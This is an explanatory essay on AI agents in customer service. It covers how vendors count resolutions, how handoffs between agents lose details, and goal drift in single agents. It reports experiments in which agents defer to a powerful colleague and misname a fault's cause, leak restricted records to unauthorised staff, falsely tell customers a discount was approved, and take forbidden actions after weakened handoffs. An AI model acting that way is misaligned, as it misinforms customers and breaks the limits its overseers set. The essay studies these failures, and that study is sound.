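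There is a good case for speed. Microsoft cites a 2017 Harvard Business Review study of more than 1,400 service representatives, in which direct, take-charge problem solvers did better than sympathetic listeners on satisfaction and on solving the problem at first contact. In Microsoft's example of the direct style, an agent handling a duplicate charge identifies it, removes it, says when the credit will appear and asks whether there is anything else to fix. That is probably the best reply to a one-off mistake, but in Salesforce's story the customer gets that reply in the third month of the same mistake and leaves.

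A second *EAIR* experiment shows how a measure of speed can favour poor work. An agent reviewed a service outage that a colleague had wrongly blamed on an outside supplier, and it could open records that showed the true cause. When the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, reviewers finished in 35.9 simulated minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 when the colleague was someone else. A manager looking only at closing times would have ranked these reviewers first. They also missed fewer deadlines. But Ma and colleagues found that they opened the fewest records and named the wrong cause in 37.5% of runs, compared with 19% to 24% when the same claim came from an intern or an unidentified agent.

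### Who declares a case solved

In a multi-agent service, several parties can decide that a case is over. A specialist reports that its sub-task succeeded. The orchestrator receives a success message for each sub-task it assigned and writes the final reply. The platform that runs the service then applies its own rule to the conversation and records a status. The customer may never say whether the case is over.

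At each step, a finished sub-task can be mistaken for a finished request. An orchestrator that stops when every assigned task has succeeded would close the phone customer's case after the refund, unless its developer had also told it to recheck the customer's message.

Vendors' rules can also substitute completing a procedure for solving the customer's problem. Intercom counts an "outcome" when its customer-service agent, Fin, completes an action it was configured to perform. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes rules that predate a change in May 2026. Under those rules, a messaging conversation could count as resolved if the customer reached the last step of a scripted answer and then stayed inactive for 72 hours, and an AI evaluation found the agent's response relevant. Reaching the end of a refund script is good evidence that the refund went through, but much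 weaker evidence that a fault outside the script was fixed.

The unit a vendor counts also matters. In Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, a session is an interaction that deals with one query or intent, and a single conversation can contain several sessions. A company using Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, could therefore record a resolved session for the refund and no session for the billing fault. Counting whole conversations avoids this, but one status then has to cover everything the customer asked for.

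### When silence counts as a resolution

Most vendors have to decide how to count a case when the customer stops writing. Many satisfied customers leave without saying so, so counting only explicit confirmations would understate how well the service works, while counting every silence as a success would overstate it.

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution by Fin, its AI agent, and charges $0.99 for either. A confirmed resolution requires the customer to say something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer. An assumed resolution requires only that the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Intercom's documentation, a customer who is frustrated by Fin's answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and the business using Fin pays for it.

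As a safeguard, Fin passes the conversation to a person by default when it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for the handoff. A cancellation threat may well trigger this. Intercom also takes a resolution off the bill if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But the phone customer might read the refund message, say nothing and open an account with a competitor, and the chat would look the same as if they were satisfied.

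A conversation can count as resolved even after the customer has asked for further help or for a person. This happens when the company has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying before giving it. Fin's telephone version costs $1.99 per outcome. For a call to count as resolved, the caller must ask a question, Fin must give at least one answer, and the call must end "for any reason".

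Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers, so companies don't pay three times for a message with three parts. But Intercom also earns the same $0.99 whether Fin deals with one part or all three, as long as the customer doesn't ask for more. If Fin ends on a question and the customer doesn't reply, the conversation doesn't count as resolved and Intercom charges nothing. Asking the phone customer whether the company ever repaid the two earlier duplicates would be good service, but it would put the $0.99 at risk, while confirming the refund wouldn't. Whether this affects Fin's behaviour depends on whether Intercom trains or tunes Fin to raise its number of resolutions.

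Zendesk, another maker of customer-service software, has a stricter test for billing. For its more advanced agents, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the customer's request, and Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass. This could catch an unanswered threat, which is in the text. But the check runs when the session ends, by default two hours after the first message in a chat and 72 hours after it in an email exchange, so it can't take next month's bill into account. Zendesk also treats one customer's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so a chat may still count as resolved if the customer gives up on it and telephones instead.

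In May 2026 Zendesk changed how it calculates the automated resolution rate on companies' dashboards. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes contained resolutions, in which the AI agent handles a request without human involvement or follow-up, from verified ones, in which further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes both. If 35 of a company's 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and 25 in contained ones, the old formula gives a rate of 35% and the new one gives 60%, with no change in what happened to any customer. Zendesk still bills only for the 35 verified resolutions, and the dashboard shows the two kinds separately, so a manager can see the stricter figure. A target based on the new combined rate would reward contained resolutions as much as verified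 ones.

The table compares how the three vendors would classify the phone customer's case if the customer read the refund message and never replied.

| Vendor | What it counts | Status after the customer's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | One outcome per conversation | Assumed resolution |
| Zendesk | One status per conversation | Contained, or verified if further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome |
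| Microsoft | One session per query or intent | Resolved, if the agent had offered a survey at the end |

Microsoft separates the two kinds of evidence in a different report. Its *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* describes a chart that splits resolved sessions into "resolved confirmed" and "resolved implied". A company using any of these products can therefore usually find out how much of its success rate comes from customers who didn't reply, if someone looks beyond the single percentage.

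Paying per resolution has advantages over the alternatives. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that a company with a fixed licence pays whether or not the software helps anyone, while a vendor paid only for results has a reason to keep improving its agents. Sierra sells its own agents this way, so it has an interest in the argument. The reasoning is sound, but it gives the vendor a reason to achieve only the agreed outcome. If that outcome is "refund completed and no further message", the vendor and the company can both be satisfied even when the customer's goal isn't met.

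### When the customer wants to leave

So far the company has lost by neglecting the threat. A retention agent, whose job is to keep customers, can make the opposite mistake. Suppose another customer writes, "I'm moving abroad. Please close my account at the end of the month." This is an unconditional request to cancel, and the customer's goal is a closed account and a final bill.

Suppose the retention agent gets 10 points for each customer who stays, gets nothing for closing an account, and loses 1 point a minute. Each offer takes two minutes, so another offer raises the agent's expected score only if its chance of success is above 20%. The agent should therefore soon give up on someone who is emigrating. Without the time penalty, any chance above zero would justify another offer, because closing the account earns nothing. The time target hurt the phone customer, but here it would protect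 the customer from repeated offers.

People have behaved similarly under such incentives. In 2014 Ryan Block, a customer of the American cable company Comcast, published a recording of a retention employee who kept demanding to know why Block wanted to leave and would not disconnect his service. Comcast apologised, and its chief operating officer, Dave Watson, then told staff in a memo that the employee had done much of what the company trained and paid him to do.

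Sierra lists "a saved cancellation" among the outcomes a company can pay for. This outcome is valuable when the customer would rather stay, as the phone customer would if the double charges stopped. It becomes a problem when the agent, or the vendor tuning it, gains from every account that stays open. A customer who tires of refusing offers and leaves the chat still has an account, so a careless definition could count the case as a saved cancellation. A rule that treats silence as success could also count it as resolved.

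The customer's goal and the company's goal therefore need separate descriptions. They coincide when the phone company fixes its billing, because the customer gets correct bills and the company keeps $600 in expected profit. They differed in the compensation experiment, where the customer wanted as much money as possible and the company had set a limit. They conflict outright when a profitable customer wants to leave.

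A company has to address the customer's goal, but its rules can limit what it grants. A service that tells a customer it can't pay more than $40 has still addressed the request, even though it refused part of it. A retention agent may reasonably ask why a customer is leaving and make one offer. If it keeps making offers and never closes the account, the sub-task of keeping the customer has replaced the customer's goal, even if the result suits the company.

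Sierra and the company agree on the criteria for each outcome in advance, so they could settle this in the contract. The company might pay for a saved cancellation only if the customer explicitly chose to stay, still has the account three months later and hasn't asked again to close it.

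## What is lost when one agent hands over to the next

Even if the phone company's orchestrator lists all three parts of the customer's request and every specialist's targets reward the right work, each recipient still works from what the previous agent put in the handoff. The orchestrator sends the case to the billing specialist, which may send it to a technical agent, which may send it to retention or to an employee.

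### What a handoff can carry

A handoff can take four main forms. The invented examples in the table show what a technical agent might receive after billing has refunded the phone customer's $30.

| Form | What the technical agent receives | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The customer's message, every reply and every tool result | Nothing, but the important sentence may sit among thousands of tokens of account data |
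| Summary | "Customer reported a double charge. Refunded $30. Customer frustrated. Please check billing setup." | Conditions, degrees of certainty and whatever the writer thought minor |
| Structured fields | Issue: duplicate charge. Status: refunded. Sentiment: negative. | Anything that has no field |
| Bare instruction | "Check this account for duplicate billing entries." | The reason for the task and the rest of what the customer wants |

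Services can mix these forms, as Deutsche Telekom does by giving its employees both a transcript and a summary.

An agent that takes over a task may do worse if it receives the full transcript, even though the transcript leaves nothing out. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Handoff Tax* on 500 programming tasks from real software projects. One model began each task and another took over partway through, with the edited files still in place. The researchers varied what else the second model received. They used a weaker and a stronger Claude model (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and a weaker and a stronger GPT model (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol), and switched in both directions.

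The table shows what share of the stronger model's advantage each pair kept. At 0%, the pair solved only as many tasks as the weaker model alone, and at 100% it solved as many as the stronger model.

| What the second model received | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
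| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No transcript | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best without the weaker model's transcript, probably because it contained wrong turns, while the weaker models did worst without the stronger model's transcript, which they could use as a guide. When the stronger Claude model took over, a task also cost more with the full transcript ($1.61 on average) than with the first model's summary ($0.75).

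Ganz and colleagues kept the original task description in every version of the handoff, and anything they removed came from the first model's work. A phone company's equivalent would be to pass on the customer's message without billing's failed lookups. In a further test, users revealed their requirements over several turns, as customers often do. The Claude pair, passing on full transcripts, kept 86% of the stronger model's advantage when the stronger model took over and 31% when the weaker one did. The second model had to do the decisive part of the work because it was the first to have all the requirements.

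Structured fields carry the information their designer planned for, but they tend to lose the rest. In the contract-review experiment by Ma and colleagues, the orchestrator condensed the chosen reviewer's report into a fixed template that had no field for who had done the review. The approval agent saw only this summary, and the reviewer's identity reached it in 9 of 240 simulated runs, so it usually couldn't tell whether the company's legal reviewer or a generalist had checked the contract. Similarly, a service desk form with fields for issue, status and sentiment would have no place for a customer's condition, such as "unless the double charges stop".

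An agent that receives only an instruction depends entirely on what the sender included. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, asked models to build AI agents for a simulated business. In one version of the test, an orchestrator gathered the requirements and a second agent wrote the code from the orchestrator's written instructions alone. Most of what is lost this way is hard to measure, so the researchers traced one exact detail, the name of the data field in which attached documents arrive. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had this name but never passed it on. In one of these builds, the finished program looked for the document under three other names and never read the contract it had to review.

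The 9.9% is a lower bound because names that the orchestrator passed on too late weren't counted as lost. The name mattered only in the three of seven tasks that involved attachments, and there it was lost in 29 of 126 builds (23%). The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost it in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. Better models therefore reduce this kind of loss. But a field name is an obvious thing to include, since the program can't work without it, and a condition that a customer mentions in half a sentence is easier to overlook.

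### Why the next agent can't recover what a summary omits

Information theory has a standard result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be what the customer wants, Y the customer's message and Z a summary that an agent writes from the message alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

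A summary can't contain more information about what the customer wants than the message it summarizes, and neither can anything the next agent works out from that summary, however well the agent reasons.

The proof takes two steps. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is the information the summary adds for someone who already has the message. It is zero because the agent wrote the summary from the message alone. The last term on the right is the information the message adds for someone who has only the summary, and it can't be negative. So I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y), and the last term equals the amount lost. An agent can still recover that information by reading the message.

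Suppose one in ten frustrated customers has threatened to leave, and the billing specialist writes "customer frustrated" about all of them. From these summaries, the next agent can do no better than assume a 10% chance that each customer has made the threat. The agent is left with the full uncertainty of about 0.47 bits per customer, which reading the messages would have removed.

The inequality holds only if the summary is the next agent's only source. An agent that can reopen the transcript, check the account or write to the customer has other sources, though the phone customer's account would show only the double charges and not the threat. The agent also needs a reason to look, and a fluent summary doesn't show that anything is missing.

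Agents don't reliably ask for missing information, either. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulated workplaces, an employee's assistant asked a question of a specialist agent with access to confidential records. The request didn't include the employee's permissions, but the specialist could use a tool to ask who the employee was and what they were allowed to see. Specialists used the tool in 6 of 90 runs, but never to ask about the employee's identity or permissions. Restricted information reached the unauthorised employee in 70 of the 90 runs.

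### Several handoffs in a row

Small losses add up when a case passes through several agents. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, it has about a 73% chance of surviving three. The phone customer's request has three parts, and the chance that all of them survive all three handoffs is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent and that no agent rereads the original message. If the third agent does reread it, the earlier losses no longer matter, and the only information lost is what that agent misses.

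Details also probably aren't all equally easy to keep. Suppose half of them are never lost and the other half survive each handoff 80% of the time. On average, 90% of details still survive a single handoff. After three handoffs, 76% remain, slightly more than if all details were equally easy to keep, but only 51% of the fragile half remain. An amount of money is probably in the sturdy half, and a threat inside an "if" clause is probably in the fragile half. If so, a company that measured only average retention would not notice that about half of its customers' threats were lost after three handoffs.

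### When a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can mention the right subject and still fail. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* using invented office tasks, such as sharing a document with another company before a deadline. Every task has a blocker, an unmet requirement that forbids some action until somebody resolves it.

A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies what is blocking the task, and another model call writes the handoff. An executor then uses the handoff to choose from a list of possible actions, without access to the full policy. In one example, the reviewer found that the security team hadn't approved a document for sharing, but the handoff described the approval as a formality that could follow later. The executor noted that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

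The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so the failures arose after the review. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or dropped the information needed to act on it. When the handoff passed the blocker on directly, it was never weakened and no executor chose a forbidden action.

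The researchers then set up conditions that encouraged five kinds of weakening. For each kind, the table gives the condition with the largest effect and an invented note that weakens the phone customer's threat in the same way.

| Kind of weakening | Equivalent at the phone company | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | "Customer frustrated." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
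| Responsibility left to the next agent | "Someone may want to follow up on the customer's concerns." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurance that the risk is low | "Billing and support agree this is a routine refund." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| An existing plan placed first | "Refund and close today. Customer also mentions repeat charges." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| An earlier case used as a precedent | "Same as last month, when a refund settled it." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

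The 97.2% comes from 72 runs in which one model simulated the successive steps within a single response, so it does not measure separate agents passing a case along. Milder versions of three of the other conditions weakened about a third of the blockers.

Compression weakened the most blockers, but handoffs that left responsibility to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. In those handoffs, the next agent could mistake an old note for authorisation, and no particular agent had the duty to get approval.

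These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs soften a requirement, because the researchers designed the conditions to cause softening. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to go ahead if it contained only caveats. Across all conditions, including those that carried the blocker forward directly, the share of weakened blockers ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% and never chose a forbidden action. The scoring seems sound, since five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing which condition each came from, and their majority agreed with the study's program 93% of the time on whether a handoff still required the executor to stop.

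A smaller comparison varied how heavily the model compressed the handoff, with 48 runs at each level. After one light summary, handoffs kept 67% of the details that the study scored. A normal handoff with two simulated steps kept 35%, three steps kept 24% and four kept 25%. Most of the loss came early and the fourth step added none, unlike the fixed loss at every step in the 90% example. But the researchers changed the wording and format along with the number of steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the steps. Even the light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers, but it caused no forbidden actions, so a test that looked only at actions would have missed the problem.

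### A threat that survives as "customer frustrated"

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by stating that some action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. A handoff that covered all four for the phone customer's threat to leave might read, "Do not close this case. The customer will leave unless the double charges stop. The billing-systems team can confirm the cause. Until it does, tell the customer that the company is investigating and when to expect an answer."

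If a customer threatens to leave and the handoff note is only "Customer frustrated", the note omits the threat. The two are related, since someone who threatens to leave is probably frustrated. But a technical agent that gets this note could add a sentence of apology and close the case, having responded to everything in the handoff.

Unlike a customer's threat, the blockers in the experiment were company rules that each specified a forbidden action. When a customer threatens to leave, the company still has to decide whether the threat should rule out any action. Some agent therefore has to turn "if you can't stop this I'm cancelling" into "do not close this case" before a handoff can preserve the constraint, and the threat can also be lost at this step.

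### Repairing the record or checking the action

Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of dealing with a damaged handoff. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all with weakened blockers, and replayed each twice. Without repair, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of these runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%.

The first remedy was to write all four facts back into the handoff. Executors then recognised the blocker 99.2% of the time and chose no forbidden actions. When the researchers restored everything except the statement that the action must stop, recognition was only 40.6%, and executors chose a forbidden action 7.0% of the time. When they left out any one of the other three facts instead, recognition stayed above 90% and executors chose no forbidden actions.

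A related test used newly written handoffs and added one fact to each. Stating only what was missing helped little: agents took forbidden actions in 73.4% of runs, compared with 81.2% when nothing was added. Adding only a stop label reduced forbidden actions to zero. For the phone customer, this suggests that "the customer wants the double charges to stop" may do little to prevent a forbidden action unless the handoff also includes "do not close this case".

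The second remedy left the handoffs alone and instructed the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were as bad as before, with 95.3% still containing a weakened blocker.

A check before closing may be enough if no one will use the record again, but customer records are often reused. The check could prompt the billing specialist to answer the cancellation threat this month, while the customer's file would still contain only "customer frustrated". An employee who opened the file after a fourth double charge could not tell that the customer had already threatened to leave.

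### A discount that nobody approved

One of Ma and colleagues' experiments followed a single fact through a chain of agents. A simulated customer wanted an 18% discount on renewing a contract. In a meeting, a finance manager was personally inclined to support it, but only the pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had submitted the request. Six agents then handled the deal. One summarised the meeting, one updated the customer database, one updated the sales forecast, one drafted an email to the customer, a sales agent decided whether to send it, and one handled approval requests. Only the agent that summarised the meeting had the transcript.

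In 38 of 150 runs (25.3%), the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. Only about 100 of the runs sent an email, so more than a third of those emails were wrong on one of these points. The rate ranged from 1 run in 15 for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2. An LLM judge scored the runs and had to support each verdict with an exact quotation.

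The loss began in the first handoff. Of the 146 first summaries that the judge could assess, 137 (93.8%) left out that the manager was giving only a tentative, personal view, while 3 misstated the decision. The false approvals mostly first appeared at the next step, in the customer database, where 43 of 150 records misstated the decision. The database's status field offered four choices, none of which meant "one manager is inclined to agree and the committee hasn't seen it". Because the summaries had usually dropped the uncertainty, the database agent had little reason to record it in the notes field, which held at most 200 characters. The description of what the discount covered stayed almost unchanged at every step.

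In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the database and the latest summary when they disagreed about the decision. It chose the version closer to an approval in 41 runs and the more cautious one in the other 9, and it never pointed out the contradiction. A similar agent at the phone company might find "refunded" in one record and "cause not found" in another, then write "resolved".

The measure closest to an unanswered cancellation threat is how well the agents passed on open issues. They misstated these issues 18.5% of the time in first summaries, 31.3% in database records, 18.0% in forecasts and 34.7% in draft emails. Forecasts were about as accurate as the first summaries, so the errors didn't simply build up from one step to the next. Errors were most common in the database, which had cramped fields, and in the emails, where an agent had to merge several sources.

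Adding four fields to the database didn't help. Of 30 runs, 12 ended with a false email, compared with 9 of 30 in the standard version, and agents consulted the approver less often than in any other version. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a completed approval field as evidence that a review took place. With a rule to prefer the more cautious record when records disagreed, there were 5 false emails in 30 runs, and agents sent as many emails as in the standard version. With 30 runs in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

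Some mistake about the discount appeared in 96 of the 150 runs, and in 60 of those, later agents caught it before anything reached the customer. (The 38 false emails are a separate count, so the two figures don't add up to 96.) Of the 60 catches, 35 came when the sales agent was deciding whether to send the email. That agent had a specific claim to question, that the company had approved a discount. But the phone company's last message, "We have refunded your $30", contains no false claim, so an agent checking it for errors would have no reason to hold it back.

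## Whether a single agent would keep the goal better

If the phone company gave one agent all its tools, the customer's own words would stay in that agent's context until the contact ended. The agent would not have to rely on a router's label of "refund" or a handoff note that reduced the cancellation threat to "customer frustrated". But agents that work alone also drift from their goals, so some of the drift in a service split among several agents would probably happen anyway.

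### Drift in agents that work alone

Arike and colleagues tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each agent traded stocks over a series of quarters, with instructions to pursue a goal such as keeping the portfolio companies' emissions low. Some stocks served that goal, while others served the competing goal of profit. In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles favoring the competing goal, but no instruction to change course. In others, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions.

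The study scored drift from 0 to 1 in two ways, both relative to an undisturbed run. Drift through action was the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invested in the right stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. Drift through inaction was the increase in the share of the portfolio still in stocks the agent should have sold.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, the emails and articles produced action scores of 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Much firmer instructions, which described the goal as the agent's only one, reduced these scores sharply but didn't reliably prevent drift when agents had to return from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and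 it drifted only slightly through inaction.

Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, usually went back to buying the right stocks but kept many of the wrong ones. A service agent that behaved this way after a long refund dispute might answer the customer's next question correctly but never return to the billing fault. Part of the customer's goal would then go unmet, even though one agent had handled the whole case.

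Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with equally long meaningless text, most drift scores fell sharply. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test on newer ones because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

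In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models in the same simulation, and the models did better. Under 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

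In a harder takeover, after 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most other models invested new money correctly but left the old holdings in place, which is again drift through inaction.

A takeover like this resembles a handoff with a full transcript. If a phone company used a cheap model for the first few messages, a better model that took over could therefore inherit the drift, even if it would have kept the goal working alone. But a model's own record can also keep it from adopting a new goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the instructions with its opposite after 15 quarters, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. Experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting, so its size at a service desk is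 uncertain.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

The investment agents had their goals in writing from the start, but customers often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects 15 models, using more than 200,000 conversations. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and calls to software tools.

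Every model scored lower on every task when the request arrived in pieces, with an average drop of 39%. Models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording caused little of the drop. On tool calls, the task closest to customer service, GPT-4.1's score fell from 95% to 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 95% to 33%.

The models often proposed a full answer before they had the whole request, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that first answer. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than when they received the whole request at once, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, even splitting a request into two pieces caused the problem.

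The phone customer put everything in the opening message, which by these results is the easiest case for a single agent. If the customer had asked for the refund first and mentioned the threat two messages later, the agent might already have settled on "refund and close".

Repeating the customer's words recovers some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the complete instruction and 59% when it got the instruction in pieces. A final message that restated all the pieces raised this to 77%. The earlier wrong answers were still in the context, which may be why the score didn't recover fully.

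Later studies found similar losses. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untrained models lost at least 31% when instructions arrived in pieces, and training recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found substantial drops across model families when simulated users also revised or redirected their requests. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. Its remedy is to have a second component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant answers. This divides the work again, but between understanding the request and carrying it out rather than between billing and technical support.

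### Customers who change their minds

A single agent must also keep up when the customer's goal changes. AgentChangeBench, the test by Rana and colleagues in which simulated customers switch goals midway, has 315 tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for airlines and 165 in retail. (Its abstract counts 2,835 task sequences.) Four measures cover different parts of the agent's work:

- Task success combines correct actions (45%), compliance with rules and expected behaviour (30%) and giving the customer the right information (25%).
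- Tool efficiency measures whether tool calls run successfully and have valid inputs.
- Redundancy is the share of tool calls that needlessly repeat others.
- Recovery time counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal.

An agent can notice a new goal without achieving it. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o noticed the most goal switches but scored 59.5% on task success, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed fewer (79.2%) but scored 69.9%. In retail, 89.1% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant, mostly because it repeated identical lookups.

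One agent handled each of these service conversations from start to finish, so the results show that avoiding handoffs doesn't guarantee success. But the simulated customers often announced that they were switching goals, and the benchmark doesn't test overlapping or conflicting goals. It also can't separate the difficulty caused by the switch from the difficulty caused by the longer conversation.

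In *When Users Change Their Minds*, a study that included a control for length, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, summarising, tool use and similar work into conversations in which a simulated user added, withdrew and replaced requirements. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got 58% to 64% of the tasks completely right when they received the final request in one message. In the conversations with the most changes, they got 18% to 26% completely right.

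In the control, the user gave the final request at the start and then confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes. The average scores, which include partial credit, were 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the control and 0.469 for the conversations with changes. The extra turns alone therefore lowered the average score by 0.044, and the changes were associated with a further drop of 0.265. This further drop probably includes the effect of receiving a request in pieces, because the conversations with changes, unlike the control, did not start with the complete request.

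The average may overstate the problem for service agents, which spend much of their time calling tools. In a larger set of tasks, scores for tool calls rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, as the number of outdated requirements grew. In a live test of an agent using delivery, shop and travel tools, changes lowered the partial-credit score by 0.103 but didn't affect the share of tasks the agent got completely right.

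Another result favours handing over to a fresh agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave one model the exact final request at the end of a conversation full of changes, its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549. The model scored 0.778 when it was given the same request without the old conversation. So outdated context can still do harm even when the customer's wishes are stated exactly alongside it. A specialist that starts with only a correct brief avoids this problem, but some agent has to write that brief first.

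### A model of when division helps

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares two risks mathematically. In the paper's model, a single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. Agents that divide the work start with short contexts but may lose something at each handoff.

In the model, a task is a chain of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. The model's assumptions are that steps fail independently, that a longer context never makes a step more reliable, and that a summary never improves on the full record after adjusting for length. Both systems get the same number of thinking tokens per step.

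Anchan and Sen measure unreliability as a loss, −ln(probability of success), so that they can add losses across steps instead of multiplying probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, each token in the context adds λ to a step's loss. Every step adds k tokens to the single agent's context. In the divided system, each step has its own agent, which starts from a summary of s tokens, and each handoff adds a loss of h.

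At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while a fresh agent carries only the summary. The single agent's extra loss is therefore λ(k(t − 1) − s). Over steps 2 to L, this adds up to λ(L − 1)(kL/2 − s). The L − 1 handoffs cost the divided system (L − 1)h. Division is better when the first total is larger than the second, which simplifies to

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In Anchan and Sen's worked example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005, and h is 0.02, so a handoff causes a failure about 2% of the time. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and dividing the work is better for longer ones. If length had no effect on reliability (λ = 0), division would never help.

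A service specialist usually takes several steps before handing over a case. If each agent takes m steps, the model's condition becomes L > 2(λs + h/m) / (λk). Suppose the phone customer's case takes 12 steps, done either by one agent or by three specialists taking four steps each, and each handoff has a 10% chance of losing something essential. With Anchan and Sen's other illustrative numbers, the chances of completing the whole case are as follows.

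| Tokens added by each step | One agent | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 79% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 42% | 55% |

The larger figure is close to the amount the order history added in Anthropic's customer-support example. The single agent is more reliable when lookups are short, because the handoffs reduce reliability more than the longer context does, but the specialists are more reliable when lookups are long. A company could also improve the single agent's relative reliability by making its tools return only the relevant lines of an account.

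The calculation is too favorable to the specialists in one respect, because the model assumes that someone has already divided the task into the right steps and assigned them all. In the model, dividing the task does harm only at the handoffs. It leaves out the case where the router never lists the customer's threat to cancel.

### What the ledger experiment measured

Anchan and Sen also ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. One system used a single agent throughout, and the other started a new agent after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous one. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the note had to include those earlier amounts. The table shows how many of 100 ledgers ended with exactly the right balance.

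| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The single agent made errors in 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and in 71% when it was above 36,000. The model predicted from these errors and a separate test of handoffs that dividing the work between agents would start to help at 10 transactions. The experiment had no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so it doesn't confirm that a single agent is better at short ones. A ledger is also easier to hand over than a customer's case, because the designers know in advance which balances and amounts the next agent will need.

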